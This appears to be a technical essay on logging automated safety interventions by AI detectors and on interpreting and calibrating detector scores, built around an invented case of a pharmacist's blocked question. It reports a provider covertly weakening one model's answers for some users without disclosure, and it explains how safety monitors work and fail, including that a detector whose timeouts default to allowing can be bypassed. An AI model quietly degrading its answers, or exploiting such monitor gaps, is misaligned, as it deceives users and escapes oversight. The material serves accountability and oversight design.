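# Logging Automated Safety Interventions in AI Systems and Making Detector Scores Readable to Operators

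## How an automated safety check stops an output, and who needs a record of it

Companies that offer AI assistants usually add automated safety checks around the language model, the program that writes the answers. Each check, or detector, estimates how likely it is that a request or an answer breaks one of the company's rules, such as a rule against helping to build weapons. If the estimate is high enough, the system intervenes immediately, without waiting for a person. It can block the answer, stop it partway through, delay it, pass the request to another model, flag the exchange for someone to read, or suspend the user's access. Logging an intervention means recording what the system did and why, so that someone who was not present can check it later.

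Some detector mistakes are obvious even without a log. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 a journalist asked Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, "What is protein?", and the question triggered a switch to a weaker model. Mistakes are harder to recognize when a question does sound dangerous but the person has a good reason to ask it.

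In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist asks an AI assistant at what doses a painkiller and a sedative become dangerous together, because a patient has prescriptions for both. A detector gives the question a score of 0.83. The system intervenes at 0.80 and above, so it blocks the answer and shows the pharmacist a short notice instead.

### The path of one request

The pharmacist's question goes first to an input check, a detector that processes requests before the model writes anything. The detector gives the text a score, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning the text is more likely to break the rule. A score of 0.83 can be read as an 83 percent chance of a violation only if someone has verified that the scores match observed frequencies. The system intervenes when the score is at or above a set value, called the threshold. Here the threshold is 0.80, so the model never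 starts an answer, the pharmacist sees the notice, and the system writes an entry in a log.

If whoever chose the threshold of 0.80 had set it at 0.85 instead, the pharmacist would have received an answer. So would everyone else whose request scored between 0.80 and 0.85, a few of whom might have been planning a poisoning. An intervention on an item that did not break the rule is a false positive. Blocking the pharmacist's question was a false positive, but the score of 0.83 doesn't show this, because if the detector uses only the text, a poisoner who typed the same words would get the same score.

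Had the question scored 0.79, the model would have begun to write, and a second detector, the output check, would have come into play. Output checks face a difficulty that input checks do not. Most assistants stream their answers, which means that they show each token (a word or a piece of one) while the model is still producing the rest, so a check that waits for the complete answer comes too late. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents an output check that gets round this by computing a score at every token:

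$$p_t = \operatorname{softmax}(W h_t + b)_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Here $h_t$ is a list of 1,024 numbers that the detector computes from the user's prompt and the answer up to token $t$. The learned weights $W$ and $b$ turn that list into two numbers, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and the softmax function rescales them so that both are positive and add up to 1. The rescaled "unsafe" number is the score $p_t$. Because the detector processes text from left to right, one pass over the answer gives a score at every token, and a system can cut the answer off at the first token where $p_t$ reaches the threshold. The previous version of HaloGuard generated a label after processing the text, and repeating this at every token would have multiplied the computation needed.

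Streaming can also reduce accuracy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) compared a detector that predicts its verdict as if it were the next word of a text with one that has an added scoring layer. Next-word prediction did better for both input and output checks, with the larger gain on inputs. The researchers still chose the scoring layer for their output check because it made streaming simpler. An input score of 0.83 and an output score of 0.83 may therefore come from detectors with different designs.

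One blocked request can produce several scores. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system in which a lightweight detector handles the vast majority of conversations, which keeps costs down. Anthropic also developed probes, small detectors that reuse numbers the model already computes. A log with a single field for "the score" therefore needs to make clear which score it holds.

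### What an intervention looks like from outside

The simplest kind of stop is a block before any output. Operators, the organisations that run products using an AI system, typically reach the model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive responses. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its API answers a blocked request with a response that has no content, a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". What the pharmacist would see on the screen depends on what the hospital's software does with that response.

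A safety check can also stop an answer when part of the text is already on the screen. Anthropic tells developers to treat such a fragment as incomplete and discard it. OpenAI can return an error mid-stream when it classifies a request as potentially suspicious cyber activity, though according to its *Cybersecurity checks*, this applies only to customers for whom it retains no data.

Delays are easier to miss. OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer from a user who may be violating its policies while it runs more checks, and the user sees the text only if it passes. OpenAI advises developers to show a loading spinner during the wait, which is sensible design but makes a safety check look like a slow server. The delay may also have been caused by earlier requests. If an account sends many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on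 everything that account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. A log entry covering only the delayed request would not explain why it was slow.

A suspension is easy to notice, but the person who loses access may have done nothing to cause it. OpenAI asks operators to send a code that identifies each end user. If an operator doesn't and suspicious cyber traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke the whole organisation's access to the relevant models. These thresholds apply to activity over time, unlike the 0.80 threshold that stopped the pharmacist's question.

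When the system switches to a fallback model, the user still gets an answer, but from a second and often less capable model. Some providers mark the switch, and some have not always done so. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that moved single messages on sensitive and emotional topics to a different model. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as writing that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". In early 2026 OpenAI rerouted suspicious cyber requests from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. The answering model's name appeared in the API request logs, but according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of one client displayed a notice at first, and the other clients were due to follow within days.

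When Anthropic's API hands a request to a fallback model, the response includes a special block marking the handover and the name of the model that answered. For about an hour after a switch, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model. Those turns have no such block, because no model declined them, although the model's name and the usage data still show the switch. A product that displays its banner only when it finds the block will therefore display it once, and the user may spend the rest of the conversation with the weaker model without realising it.

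The least visible interventions keep the same model but change how it works. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that if a detector picks up a possible attempt to generate spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model's behaviour throughout a conversation. The user still gets an answer and has little way of telling that the added instructions changed it.

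Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example. It openly passed requests on cybersecurity or biology to a less powerful model. But Anthropic also worried about speeding up other developers' work on powerful AI, so Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests on building frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the safety report it publishes with a model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the protest that followed within hours. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) reproduces part of the original passage, which listed the methods: changes to the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal state to push its behaviour in one direction) and extra training of a small set of weights. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03 percent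 of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

Anthropic soon backed down and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model, according to the 11 June changelog in its *System Card* (2026). *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's argument for secrecy in full. Anthropic argued that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be robust and takes time to build, whereas a hidden one can have a narrower target and produce very few false positives. The first claim seems right, but the second is hard for anyone outside the company to check. Users who do not know about an intervention cannot complain that it was a mistake, so complaints would have stayed low whatever the true error rate.

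### A detector's block and a model's own refusal

Developers also train models to decline requests themselves, which produces ordinary text such as "I can't help with that". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this from a detector's intervention, which carries the stop reason "refusal", and from a failed input validation check, which produces an error code. Many products use both trained refusals and detectors. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and also ran separate detectors over the traffic.

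A detector's block and a model's own refusal might look nearly the same on the pharmacist's screen, but examining and correcting them takes different steps. A detector's block has a score, a threshold and perhaps a category, and a person can move the threshold. A model's refusal has no separate score or threshold, and software can't identify it by its stop reason, so a person or another detector has to check the text of the answers to find it. Correcting it involves rewording the request, changing the model's instructions or retraining the model. A complaint that "the assistant refused" is therefore not enough to start an investigation, because it doesn't specify which of the two happened.

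### Who asks what of the record

In the invented case, the user is the pharmacist, who has a patient waiting and mainly wants to know whether someone can undo the block in time. The operator is the hospital, including the staff who run the assistant. They can tolerate one bad block, but they need to know whether it keeps happening, since repeated bad blocks on drug interactions would mean that the product does not suit a pharmacy. A reviewer re-examines an intervention and can uphold or reverse it. To decide whether this block was right, the reviewer needs to see the question and know that a pharmacist asked it.

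The provider, which develops the model and usually runs its built-in checks, shares the hospital's interest in repeated errors. It looks for them across all its customers, because a pattern too faint to notice in one hospital may be obvious in a hundred. A regulator is likely to care less about this one blocked question than about who set the 0.80 threshold, on what evidence, and whether they knew how many legitimate questions it would stop.

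These parties do not all have the same information. In the example, the provider has the score and the threshold, while the hospital knows who asked and why. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compares AI development to a supply chain in which several organisations share responsibility for one system and failures emerge where one organisation's work meets another's. A block that looks reasonable to the provider but absurd to the hospital is one such failure.

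The regulator asks about accountability as well as fault. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a regulator, a court or the hospital's own patient safety committee. The actor has to be a person or an organisation, because a detector cannot justify its conduct and penalising one would be pointless. The obligation therefore falls on whoever built the detector, set its threshold or decided to use it on a hospital ward.

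The logs engineers already keep to find software faults are usually not enough to record safety interventions. The first reason is that a detector's refusal reaches the operator's software with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success. Anthropic warns developers that monitoring based only on error rates will miss these refusals. If the request was part of a batch, its result is also counted as "succeeded". The hospital's error log therefore has no entry for the pharmacist's question.

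An engineer can fix that in an afternoon, but it is harder to add information that debugging logs were never meant to hold. The tools that developers use to track models record settings, code versions and measurements, but Ojewale and colleagues observe that they often leave out who approved a change, under what conditions and why. Both scenarios in their paper, a bank's chatbot and an assistant that drafts clinical notes, involve this gap. In the second, recommended follow-up for abnormal test results comes late at a health system. Its safety team needs to know which version of the assistant was running and who approved its wider use, and has to piece this together from vendor documents, configuration files and email threads.

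Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail instead, a chronological record in which any later alteration would be detectable. It records when a safety check triggers and the human decisions that shaped the check, with the owner's name and a rationale for each decision. For the pharmacist's question, the hospital's safety committee could then trace the block at 0.83 back to the person who approved the 0.80 threshold. A log cannot supply either part of what Bovens describes, so the committee would still have to question that person and be able to act on the answers. Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that an audit trail has a technical limit because it establishes the order of events but not their causes. The committee would learn that the question scored 0.83, but not why a detector gave that score to a pharmacist's routine check.

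## What the record of one intervention has to contain

A stranger who opens the log months after the pharmacist's question, when nobody involved remembers it, should be able to establish what the system stopped, why, under which settings and on whose authority. A record that answers those four questions is, for practical purposes, good enough to hold people to account. A field belongs in the record if it helps to answer one of them, and any other field can stay in the engineers' ordinary logs.

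Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, sets a similar test for automated decisions in general: an independent third party should be able to determine from the record whether the decision-making process was adequate to the risk. Solozobov compared more than 25 existing log formats and found none that met this test. Machine-learning tools record the model and its output, rule engines record which rule applied, and monitoring tools record server health, but nothing requires these records to be linked for each decision.

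The comparison serves to introduce Solozobov's own format, so Solozobov was likely to find a gap in the others. Still, one of the reviewed formats suggests that the gap is real. It extends FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health records, with the model's version and a confidence score, but Solozobov's summary of its fields includes no threshold or human override. A hospital using it could learn that the pharmacist's question scored 0.83, but not that the threshold for blocking was 0.80.

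### From the four questions to the fields

To find out what the system stopped, the stranger needs an event identifier, a request identifier, and the time. The request identifier matters most because it lets the provider and the hospital match their records with certainty. If they match records by time alone on a busy ward, a difference of a few seconds between their clocks can lead them to attach the wrong question to a block.

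The reviewer also needs the question itself. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that, to protect privacy, an event can contain a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) and a redacted summary, with a pointer to a fuller log under stricter access. The pointer is essential because nobody can recover the question from a hash, which only lets someone confirm that a text produced later is the same text.

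To explain the block, the record should give the detector's name and version, the stage at which it ran, and the score in every category it covers. The highest score, which triggered the block, isn't enough on its own to predict whether a correction will work. Suppose the invented question scored 0.83 for poisoning and 0.78 for self-harm. If the provider raises this hospital's poisoning threshold to 0.85, the question goes through. If the self-harm score had been 0.81, the same change would not have unblocked the question, because the self-harm score would also have been over its threshold.

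The record needs the threshold in force at the time of the intervention, because a link to the current configuration goes out of date. Settings may also differ between customers of the same provider. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, for example, describes default safety settings for Azure OpenAI that customers can configure. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts a cybersecurity format to AI and includes a field for the comparison operator as well as the threshold. The operator matters when a score equals the threshold. If both are 0.80, the system blocks the request under "at or above" but answers it under "above". The record also needs the version number of the written policy, since a reviewer can't judge whether a question broke the rule without the wording that applied that day.

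*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) goes further, with a system that checks actions that AI agents (models that operate other software) propose to take. The system ties each decision to the time and to a hash of all the policies then in force, so that an auditor can replay an old decision under the old rules. The replay gives the same result because the system applies fixed rules to frozen inputs. A safety detector, however, is a learned model that the provider may retire, so replaying the pharmacist's question would also require the provider to keep the old detector.

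The record also has to include the action taken, the model that answered, and the message shown to the user. After a switch to a fallback model, a reviewer who doesn't know which model wrote the answer may blame the wrong one for a mistake in it. The message belongs in the record because it affects what the user does next. A pharmacist who reads "try rephrasing" will probably try again, while one who reads "this request violates our policy" may give up and worry about losing access.

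Someone who was not involved needs to be able to learn from the record who approved the settings and who later reviewed the block. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from the security organisation OWASP that audit logs capture the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome. The requirement does not cover the approver's reason, which an accountability forum would probably ask about first.

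### The pharmacist's record in full

The table shows a complete record for the invented case. Every name, number and date in it is invented.

| Field | Entry in the invented case | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Event and request identifiers | INT-20931; request 7F3A | Provider; the hospital copies the request identifier |
| Times | Received 14 September 2026, 10:42:07.27 UTC; blocked 10:42:07.31 | Provider |
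| Deployment and user | Ward assistant; user 5518, pharmacist on duty | Hospital |
| Content | Hash of the question; pointer to the full text, open to reviewers only | Provider and hospital |
| Stage | Input check, before any output | Provider |
| Detector and version | Harm-input detector, version 4.2 | Provider |
| Detector status | Finished normally, no retries | Provider |
| Category scores | Poisoning 0.83; self-harm 0.78; illegal drugs 0.31; violence 0.02 | Provider |
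| Threshold | 0.80 in every category; intervene at or above | Provider |
| Policy version | Dangerous substances policy, version 12 | Provider |
| Authority for the threshold | Change record C-118, 5 September 2026: lowered from 0.85 to 0.80; approver and grounds in that record | Provider |
| Action | Block | Provider |
| Model that answered | None | Provider |
| Message shown | "The assistant can't answer this question." | Hospital |
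| Review | Medication safety lead opened the question at 11:20 and reversed the block at 11:26 | Hospital |
| Reviewer's reason | "Ward pharmacist checking two current prescriptions. Fine for clinical staff; I would not release it to an unknown user." | Hospital |

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool that looks for gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, has a shorter list of six mandatory fields: the system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and risk flags. A log with all six could still fail the stranger's test, because none of them is a threshold or a reason. *ComplianceAtlas* also flags the lack of a link to the system's version as a separate fault. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) interprets the Act's itemised minimum as binding only one narrow class of system.

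Without the threshold in the pharmacist's record, an outside reader can't tell a malfunction from a badly chosen setting. A block at a score of 0.83 follows the rule if the threshold was 0.80 but breaks it if the threshold was 0.85. Both thresholds were in force within the same two weeks, so looking up today's setting wouldn't show which one applied. Nobody would know whether to complain to the engineers or to the person who chose the threshold.

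The record has to include the detector's version, because running the question again proves little without it. If the provider reruns the question in December and gets 0.61, the detector may have improved since September, or the September score may have come from a temporary fault. The version also helps explain clusters of complaints. If pharmacists at six hospitals start complaining in the same week and the version hasn't changed, the lowered threshold is the most likely cause.

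The record needs the reviewer's reason as well as the outcome, because "reversed" alone doesn't show who should get an answer next time. If the reviewer had thought the question harmless from anyone, the provider would have reason to correct the detector for all its customers. This reviewer allowed it because a pharmacist on duty had asked, which supports special settings for the hospital's clinical staff but not a looser check for the public.

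### What investigators could establish in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how much investigators can learn from a record of detector outputs. On the evening of 18 March, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's data from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a table that lists, with times, how the system classified the woman, where it predicted she would go, and what the car did.

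Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds the classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other", but never to pedestrian. With each switch the system discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane, although she was walking into the car's path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it classified her as a bicycle fully in that path, but by then avoiding a collision required harder braking than the design allowed.

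The system then did nothing about the hazard for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The person in the driver's seat received no alert when the delay began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

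Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the car slowed from 44.6 to 43.8 miles per hour because, according to its recorded motion plan, it was going to turn right at the next intersection. A log of completed actions alone would have made this look like an early reaction to the pedestrian. The record also showed when the system suppressed its braking, so investigators could separate the time it took to recognise the hazard from the one-second delay that followed. An AI product that delays an intervention, perhaps to let a second detector confirm the first, needs to log the delay for the same reason.

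Because of a slight communication delay, investigators could not tell from the data whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. The record therefore needs separate times for a planned action and its execution. If a system stops an answer partway through, these would be the time the score crossed the threshold and the time the text stopped appearing, since the user may have read another sentence in between.

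The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the exact software version, 2018.071.3p1, so the investigators' account of the suppression rule applies to the program that was driving that night. Because the crash's sensor data had been stored, Uber was later able to replay it through a newer version. According to the company, the new software would have classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber was simulating its own fix, so the result is weak evidence that the fix would work on the road.

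The NTSB found that the main cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Investigators knew from a camera facing into the car that she had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The driving system's data showed only when she touched the controls.

### The people around the detector

Uber was relying on that operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. Logs of AI systems commonly have the same gap, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. It argues that logging inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is not enough where people and high-risk AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. Its minimum schema has six parts: transfers of authority, the system's declared role compared with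 its observed one, oversight checkpoints, repair episodes (fixing a misunderstanding), grounding signals (making sure that both sides have understood the same thing), and who owned the final decision.

Two of these would change how a reviewer sees the invented case. The hospital may have declared the assistant a reference tool while ward staff use it as the last check before giving a drug. A block then removes a safety check that the hospital hasn't declared, and no detector score would show this. Repair episodes matter because the pharmacist might have rephrased the question twice before giving up. Linking the three entries would make them look less like separate suspicious requests about drug doses and more like one person struggling to get an answer.

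The paper applies its schema to a made-up hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice. Describing a known failure with the right categories is much easier than capturing it as it happens, because software can record a time automatically but someone has to judge what role a system is playing on a hospital ward. The paper's legal argument is also open to dispute. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) agrees that a log can satisfy the letter of the EU AI Act's recording duty and still fail to support oversight, but it finds a stronger basis for the complaint in the Act's separate article on human oversight.

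Even recording who checked a result can be difficult. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging system identified the customer organisation but not the individual. Fixing this would have required changing how users log in and might have raised privacy problems.

### Failed checks and near misses

Many of the events a stranger would need to see in the log are ones in which the system didn't intervene. Suppose the detector had timed out on the pharmacist's question. If the system let the question through, a log that records only interventions would have no entry, and an investigator might conclude that the detector found the question harmless. If the system blocked it, the pharmacist would see the usual notice, and a later reader might take the block as evidence of a suspicious request, even though the detector never produced a score.

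The entry for a failed check should include the type of error, how long the system waited, any retries, what the system did by default, and who chose that default. A default of allowing the action needs particular scrutiny, because anyone who can make the detector time out can then get past it. For agents, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues take a middle course between allowing and blocking, and send any action that matches no rule to a person for review. Waiting for review is sensible for a change to a company's servers, but less so when a pharmacist has a patient waiting.

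*Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes a log for AI workflows in which a successful retry does not erase the failed attempt before it. Likewise, if the detector fails once and then returns 0.83, the log should keep both results. Otherwise a detector that fails on every tenth request could look perfectly reliable.

The logging system can fail too. Uber's driving system responded to data-recording problems by sounding an alert and immediately handing control back to the operator. A hospital probably wouldn't want its assistant to shut down whenever a log entry fails to save, but the log should at least show when the gap began and ended, so that nobody takes missing entries to mean that no interventions occurred.

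Scores just below the threshold are also easy to lose. A log of only blocked requests shows which ones a higher threshold would have released, but not what a lower threshold would have caught. Before moving the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80, the provider needed to know how many requests scored between those values and what sort of requests they were, and a log of blocks alone had none of them. Recording every score lets operators count these requests, and keeping a sample of the texts lets them check whether they are poisoning attempts or pharmacists' questions.

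### Approvals and threshold changes as log entries

Lowering the threshold affected far more people than the pharmacist's block did, so it needs its own entry. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that records changes like this in the same log as technical events. Small pieces of code called emitters write the technical entries from tools developers already use. Training produces events such as FineTuneStart and Evaluation, deployment produces DeploymentCompleted and ServingConfigChanged, and live operation produces GuardrailTriggered and IncidentOpened. In the invented case, the block would be logged as GuardrailTriggered and the lowered threshold as ServingConfigChanged.

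People write the other entries. An Approval authorises something, such as a wider release. A RiskWaiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose. An Attestation states, for example, that an evaluation was complete. Each entry lists its owner, the rationale, the models or deployments it covers, any conditions, and references to supporting documents. If the hospital had negotiated a threshold of 0.90 for its pharmacists for three months, a RiskWaiver would record who accepted the extra risk and when the arrangement ended. Nobody would then need to look for a fault when blocks increased in the fourth month. All the entries share one timeline, so an auditor can also check whether an approval came before or after the change.

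The events share a core that includes the time, the actor, the event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. It has no dedicated field for a score, threshold or detector version, so those would go into a free-form "details" field, where two providers may well use different names for the same thing. To address this, Ojewale and colleagues propose a profile for each sector that adds required fields and rules. One of their examples requires an Approval before any deployment is complete. A similar rule for threshold changes would expose any made without approval.

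They also built a small open-source Python library to show that the design works. It attaches to common tools for training and serving models, and a command-line program prompts approvers for their rationale and logs the answer. The ready-made emitters cover only datasets, training, and ordinary requests and responses, so a developer would have to use the library's general-purpose logger to record a block by a safety detector. The paper supports the claim that such a log is easy to start, but it reports no trial with auditors or regulators, so it doesn't show whether investigators would find the log useful.

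An approval is of little use if its only rationale is "improves safety". Cilla Ugarte and colleagues use separate fields for the justification of a threshold, the criterion for accepting the remaining risk, and any consultation that informed the threshold. When they tested a credit-scoring model for gender disparity, they took the threshold of 0.80 from a published rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A safety detector's threshold is unlikely to have a similar norm to support it, so the provider would have to cite its own measurements of what the detector stops at each threshold. A good way to produce them, suggested by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, is to run a fixed set of cases under the old and new settings and list every decision that changes. Such a list for change C-118 might have shown the approver the pharmacists' questions before anyone on a ward saw a notice.

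### What full logging costs

Starting a log seems to take little work. The company in *Engaged AI Governance* needed about 32 person-hours to set up an open-source tool that traces the model's inputs and outputs. The tool produced a useful technical log, but not a full record of human decisions, because reviewer names were missing.

The overhead of logging is less certain. Ojewale and colleagues describe their library's overhead as modest but report no measurements, and they warn that live systems can generate millions of records, which people can search only with good tools. Solozobov estimates that existing tamper-evident logs could handle the proposed format at production speeds, but bases this on published benchmarks of other systems with smaller entries. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues did test a working service, which handled 40,040 requests without a failure. This is reassuring for a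 company's internal agents, but it is far fewer requests than a popular assistant receives.

Solozobov handles the volume by keeping basic time data for every event, fuller records for a sample of the events that exceed a threshold, and complete evidence for high-stakes decisions. Sampling is a poor fit for safety interventions because any blocked user may complain. If a pharmacist complains, the hospital needs a record of the blocked question in order to respond.

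Keeping a full record of every intervention should be practical, because interventions can be rare. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 to affect 0.03 percent of traffic, which would produce about 300 full records per million requests. Broader detectors will trigger more often, but even a rate a hundred times higher would require full records for only 3 percent of traffic. Failed checks and threshold changes should get full records too. Every other request needs only a short line with its identifier, the time, the detector's version and the scores. At 200 bytes each, a million lines take up 200 megabytes.

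Output checks that score every token would produce far more data, since a 500-token answer has 500 scores in each category. If an answer passes, the highest score and its position are probably enough. If the system stops an answer, the whole sequence of scores is worth keeping, because a single spike and a steady climb suggest different faults. The changing classifications in Tempe pointed to a fault in a similar way.

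The remaining problems are mainly privacy and reviewers' time rather than storage. The full text of a blocked question may contain a patient's details, so keeping it creates a privacy risk that keeping only the score does not. Writing reasons also takes time, and a reviewer with forty cases to clear in a morning may type "ok" in every box. A hospital that wants useful reasons will have to give its reviewers time to write them.

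## What a detector's score measures

On a busy public assistant, the chance that the pharmacist's question broke the rule could easily be about half of one percent, though most people would read its score of 0.83 as an 83 percent chance. Even a score that matches observed frequencies on a test set overstates the chance of a violation when violations are much rarer in real traffic than in the test.

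### Where the number comes from

Most detectors first produce a raw number called a logit, which can take any positive or negative value. The sigmoid function then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid converts a logit of 0 to a score of 0.5, and a logit of 1.59 to 0.83. Larger logits always give larger scores, so requests stay in the same order, but the sigmoid does not ensure that a score matches how often requests with that score break the rule. The same is true of the softmax in HaloGuard 2.0's output check, because a softmax over two classes equals a sigmoid of the difference between the two logits.

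Guard models are language models trained to label a text with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Software has to compute the score from the probabilities that the model gives these two words. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.0083 and "safe" 0.0017, and spreads the other 99 percent over the rest of its vocabulary, the score is 0.0083 divided by 0.0100, or 0.83. A model that gave the two words 0.83 and 0.17 would get the same score, and the log would not show that the first model had a 99 percent chance of writing something else.

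A high score can also favour allowing an action rather than stopping it. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) presents a guard for AI agents that chooses between executing an action, asking a person and refusing. Unless refusal is the most likely choice, the guard's score is the probability of executing divided by the combined probability of executing and asking, so 0.83 favours executing the action. Chen and colleagues could compute this score because they had access to the model's token probabilities, which the closed commercial models in their comparison don't expose.

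A linear probe produces a different kind of number. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives the formula:

$$z = w^\top h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of the answering model's internal numbers at one token, $w$ holds the learned weights and $b$ is an offset. A score above 0 indicates the unwanted property. The score has no upper limit and is not a probability, so 0.83 means only that the token lies on the harmful side of the boundary. A system can act on the score without converting it to a probability. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google probes that trigger a safeguard when the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose that threshold by weighing false positives against misses on a validation set.

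Other scores are closer to a grade of severity. *FlexGuard* (2026) rates content from 0 to 100 and suggests thresholds of 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. Dividing the grade by 100 gives a number that looks like a probability but still measures severity. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation APIs out of their tests because these services' scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

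A score of 0.83 can therefore mean different things when it comes from different detectors. Even a detector that ranks requests sensibly may have its threshold in the wrong place. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions was valid. Half of them were, but the model answered "yes" every time. Yet when one valid and one invalid conclusion were picked at random, the model's raw preference for "yes" was stronger for the valid one about 89 percent of the time. Its answers didn't reflect this difference because the threshold for answering "yes" was too low.

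### Calibration and its error

A score is calibrated if it agrees with observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition: among 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. No finite test can check this at every possible value, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

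$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. The next table shows the calculation for an invented test of 1,000 verdicts.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
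| 0.6 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.040 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 0.086 |

The ECE is 8.6 percent, and the detector is overconfident in every bin. The choice of bins affects the ECE a little. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, one system's ECE ranged from 4.2 to 4.8 percent as the number of bins rose from 5 to 50.

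Confidence in this table is the detector's probability for whichever verdict it gave, so it differs from the score in the pharmacist's log when the verdict is "safe". A request with a score of 0.15 counts as a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 0.85 and goes into the same bin as a request with a score of 0.85. Suppose the 200 verdicts in that bin are half "safe" and half "unsafe", and that 90 percent of the "safe" ones are correct but only 50 percent of the "unsafe" ones are. The table would show that 70 percent of the verdicts were correct, although half of the flagged requests in the bin were harmless. An operator who wants to dispute a block needs the figure for "unsafe" verdicts alone.

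A detector's overall expected calibration error (ECE) can hide large differences between harmful and harmless items. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several language models on the same roughly 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged most of the harmless items, and its ECE was 73 percent on those, 3 percent on the harmful items and 36.8 percent overall. A detector with a low ECE can also miss many harmful items. Among the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE but missed 54 percent of the harmful items, more than any other.

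### Temperature scaling

If a detector is overconfident, its provider can often improve the scores without retraining it. Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling, which divides the logit by a single number $T$ before the last step. For a detector with two classes, the corrected score is

$$\sigma(z/T)$$

The provider chooses $T$ on labelled examples held out of training, using a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. A value above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. If $T$ is 3.5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.79 and the pharmacist's 0.83 becomes 0.61.

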